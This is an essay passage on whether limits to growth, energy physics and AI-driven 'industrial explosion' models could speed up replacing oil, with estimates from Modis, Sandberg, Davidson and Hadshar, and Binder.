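*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) makes a more general objection to Kurzweil. Nothing physical grows exponentially forever, so every apparent exponential must be the start of an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts this but expects the slowdown to come too late to matter. Modis therefore tried to estimate how much growth is left once a trend becomes important.

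When logistic growth has reached a proportion p of its ceiling, the matching exponential curve is higher by p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling the difference is 15%, which Modis considers large enough for anyone to tell the two curves apart. A trend that still looks exponential could therefore already be at 13% of its ceiling, with only a seven- or eightfold increase left. In Modis's historical examples, growth began to transform society at 7–13% of the ceiling, so at most a 14-fold increase remained. He concluded that this was too little to produce a singularity.

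The argument that growth must end is sound, but Modis's ceilings have not held up well. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow at most eightfold. Nvidia's largest graphics chip in 2012 had about 7 billion transistors, while each half of its 2024 Blackwell chip has 104 billion, nearly 15 times as many. Modis's curve for American oil implied that annual production was in permanent decline, just as shale was raising it. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at a third of the population, although he allowed that it would eventually rise further. Nearly three-quarters of the world's people are now online.

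Even if Modis's rule were reliable, it would leave room for solar power to replace a lot of oil. If solar power is now at the point where a trend becomes important, its ceiling under the rule is 7 to 14 times today's output, or 19,000 to 39,000 TWh a year. Road transport would need 9,700 TWh a year.

### How much energy a singularity needs

Anders Sandberg, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, asked in *Energy requirements of the singularity* how much energy technological acceleration would take. He lists nine meanings of "singularity" with very different energy needs. If it means the emergence of superhuman AI, nobody knows how much energy it would take, because success might depend on a few clever insights or on an enormous amount of computation. If it means only that progress becomes impossible to predict, it requires no particular amount of energy. If it means infinite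 growth, it is physically impossible, because even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light can reach only a finite amount of matter in a given time.

Whether energy limits accelerating progress in general depends on how well efficiency keeps up. When Sandberg was writing, the world's computing capacity doubled every 18 months and calculations per joule doubled every 19 months, so computers' total energy use hardly changed. This is no longer true for AI, because companies are adding computing capacity much faster than chips are becoming more efficient.

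Efficiency gains must also end eventually. According to Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information has to release at least this much energy as heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, so each one uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is enough to erase about 250 million bits at the minimum energy per bit. But one multiplication takes many small logical steps, most of which erase information. If a multiplication erases 1,000 bits, the chip uses about 250,000 times the minimum energy. If chips' energy efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, as it does now for leading AI chips, they would reach the minimum in about 37 years.

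Sandberg estimated that computers would reach the Landauer limit around 2048, assuming that efficiency kept doubling every 19 months, as the trends of the time suggested. Jonathan Koomey, after whom Sandberg names this trend, reported in *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”, is in IEEE Spectrum this month* (2015) that it had already slowed to a doubling every 2.7 years after 2000. Ordinary transistors will probably stop improving well before the limit, because they also lose energy in wires and need a safety margin against errors. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go below the limit, though it would still have to erase errors.

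The physical minimum will therefore matter little over the next decade or two, when energy use will depend mainly on how many chips companies build.

### Robots that build robots

The strongest argument against the fourth premise is that AI could make industry grow much faster. Today a country can build more factories but can't quickly produce more people to work in them. If AI and robots could do all the work, factories could build the robots needed to run more factories.

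*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviewed this argument. It defines explosive growth as around 30% a year, about ten times the rate of recent decades and enough to double the economy in under three years. In standard economic models, growth can become this fast if AI can substitute for workers in general, because companies can then use their output to add both machines and AI workers, and some of those workers come up with ideas that raise everyone's productivity. Erdil and Besiroglu found this plausible but thought high confidence was unjustified, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks.

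Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, has made a similar case in interviews, citing the short energy payback time of solar panels and the low cost of mass-produced robots.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and giving advice in real time. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of 2 from more productive workers, 3 from better-run companies and 2 from office workers moving to manual jobs. Multiplying these factors probably counts some gains twice, since well-run companies are productive partly because they have good workers. Twice as many manual workers would also need more tools and machines. But even doubling the output of electricians and heat-pump installers would help replace oil.

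In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots could double in "on the order of a year" with current physical technology. The last doubling took six years. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things and copy themselves even faster.

Growth would also accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and the cost of a robot halves after every three doublings, as it would if robots followed the average for the whole economy. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. After just over five years, there would be 512 times as many robots. If this pattern continued forever, the number of robots would become infinite after six years. Davidson and Hadshar expect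 physical limits to stop the acceleration before then, perhaps when doubling takes days or weeks.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes a similar estimate using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what buildings and machines each one uses. Binder replaced human workers with robots and chips in the 2017 tables and calculated the fastest the whole system could grow. Output doubled about once a year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it. When Binder included construction delays, doubling still took well under two years.

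A simplified version shows how the calculation works. If each $100 of equipment can produce $69 worth of new equipment a year, after paying for materials and repairs, and the economy reinvests everything, it grows at a continuous rate r of 0.69, which means that it doubles every year. If new equipment takes d years to start working, the growth rate g is lower:

g = r × exp(−gd)

| Delay before new equipment starts working | Time for output to double |
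|---|---|
| None | 1 year |
| 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 2 years | 2 years |
| 5 years | 3.1 years |
| 10 years | 4.6 years |

Construction delays slow a self-expanding industry a lot but don't stop it. If everything took 5 to 10 years to build, as new grid infrastructure does now, this economy would still grow by about 16–25% a year.

Binder expects growth to start below full speed because today's factories would have to build the first robots. In his model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in another two. At that initial pace, the world could add the electricity needed for all road transport in about 19 months.

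### Oil in a fast-growing economy

Binder expects oil to be the one natural resource that would run short in an economy that doubled every year. The world has about 42 years of oil reserves at the present rate of use. If oil use also doubled every year, those reserves would last less than five years, and oil companies could not drill nearly fast enough to extract them. Growth this fast would therefore bring forward the oil shortage that peak-oil writers feared.

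But it would also provide the means to replace the oil. Binder estimates that, at today's production costs, an economy powered by solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double. On that estimate, doing without oil, coal and gas would roughly halve the speed of the explosion. This would limit acceleration, but much less than the fourth premise requires.

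Davidson and Hadshar also doubt that resources would stop growth, and cite peak oil as a predicted limit that turned out to be wrong. Binder argues that minerals matter little because mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow growth. This argument is less convincing, because a cheap input can still cause a long delay. Transformers are a tiny part of the cost of a data centre, yet waiting for them can delay it for years. New mines are also slow to open, however small mining's share of the economy is.

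None of this can happen until AI can do nearly all human work, including physical work. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were "not close" to that.

### Which delays AI could shorten

Until then, AI will mostly speed up the thinking parts of a project. Suppose a power line takes eight years, with two for design and engineering studies, three for permits, and three for manufacturing and construction. If AI did the design and studies a hundred times faster, the line would still take about six years.

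Research could run into the same limit. If AI helps scientists produce promising ideas faster than laboratories can test them, testing becomes the bottleneck.

Testing matters most for the uses of oil that still lack a good substitute. Google DeepMind announced in 2023 that one of its models had predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals, some of which might be useful in batteries. In the same year, researchers reported that an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, although other chemists disputed that they were new. A battery maker still has to find out whether a promising material survives years of charging. Heat and rapid cycling can speed up ageing but don't reproduce it exactly. Even so, better predictions could considerably shorten the formative phase of a new technology by sparing companies many failed attempts. This would probably help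 synthetic jet fuel more than electric cars, which are already past that phase.

*Grid connections* are delayed partly by engineering studies, which AI could speed up. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, began working with Google in 2025 on AI tools to process applications faster. Faster studies would help projects that can use existing lines, but they wouldn't shorten the wait for a new transformer where the grid needs one.

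*Permits* take time because people disagree. AI can draft an environmental assessment in hours, but opponents can use it to draft objections just as quickly. Governments could shorten this stage without any new technology. xAI built its Memphis data centre quickly by not waiting for the grid, but the pollution that followed shows why neighbours want a say. Binder expects that if one place forbids rapid building, the building will move to a place that allows it. This is plausible for factories but not for power lines, which have to be built where they are needed.

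Reaching ore can take years even after someone has found it. KoBold Metals, an American company that uses AI in exploration, announced in 2024 that a copper deposit in Zambia was unusually large and rich, but it doesn't expect to begin production until the 2030s. Miners have to sink shafts and build roads and processing plants first. Robots might eventually speed up that work by doing it around the clock.

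AI could shorten the delay from *existing equipment* by reducing how many new cars the world needs. Otherwise, this looks like the delay that intelligence can do least about, since a clever design for a new car does not wear out the old ones. If the world's 1.35 billion cars each travel 13,000 km a year, they cover about 17.6 trillion km in total. A self-driving electric taxi might travel 80,000 km a year, including 56,000 km with passengers. About 310 million of these taxis could cover the whole distance, and building them would take four years at the present rate of car production. Replacing the fleet with privately owned electric cars takes 15 to 20 years.

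That is an upper limit, because many people would refuse to give up their own cars, rural areas would be expensive to serve, and cheap rides would increase travel. Companies currently run driverless taxis in only a few cities. Still, if taxis took over half of all driving, they would save about half of the petrol even if people kept all their old cars.

The date when AI becomes able to do physical work matters as much as what it could do afterwards. Suppose oil supply starts to fall by 2% a year now, while replacement stays on its current course and saves about 1 mb/d more each year. The shortage would be about 5 mb/d after five years and 9 mb/d after ten. If the robots arrived in the early 2030s, the world would already have faced a shortage about as large as the one in mid-2026. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will come in 2030 or 2050. If it came in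 2050, people would have to do nearly all the work of replacing oil, using today's technologies and whatever help less capable AI could give them.
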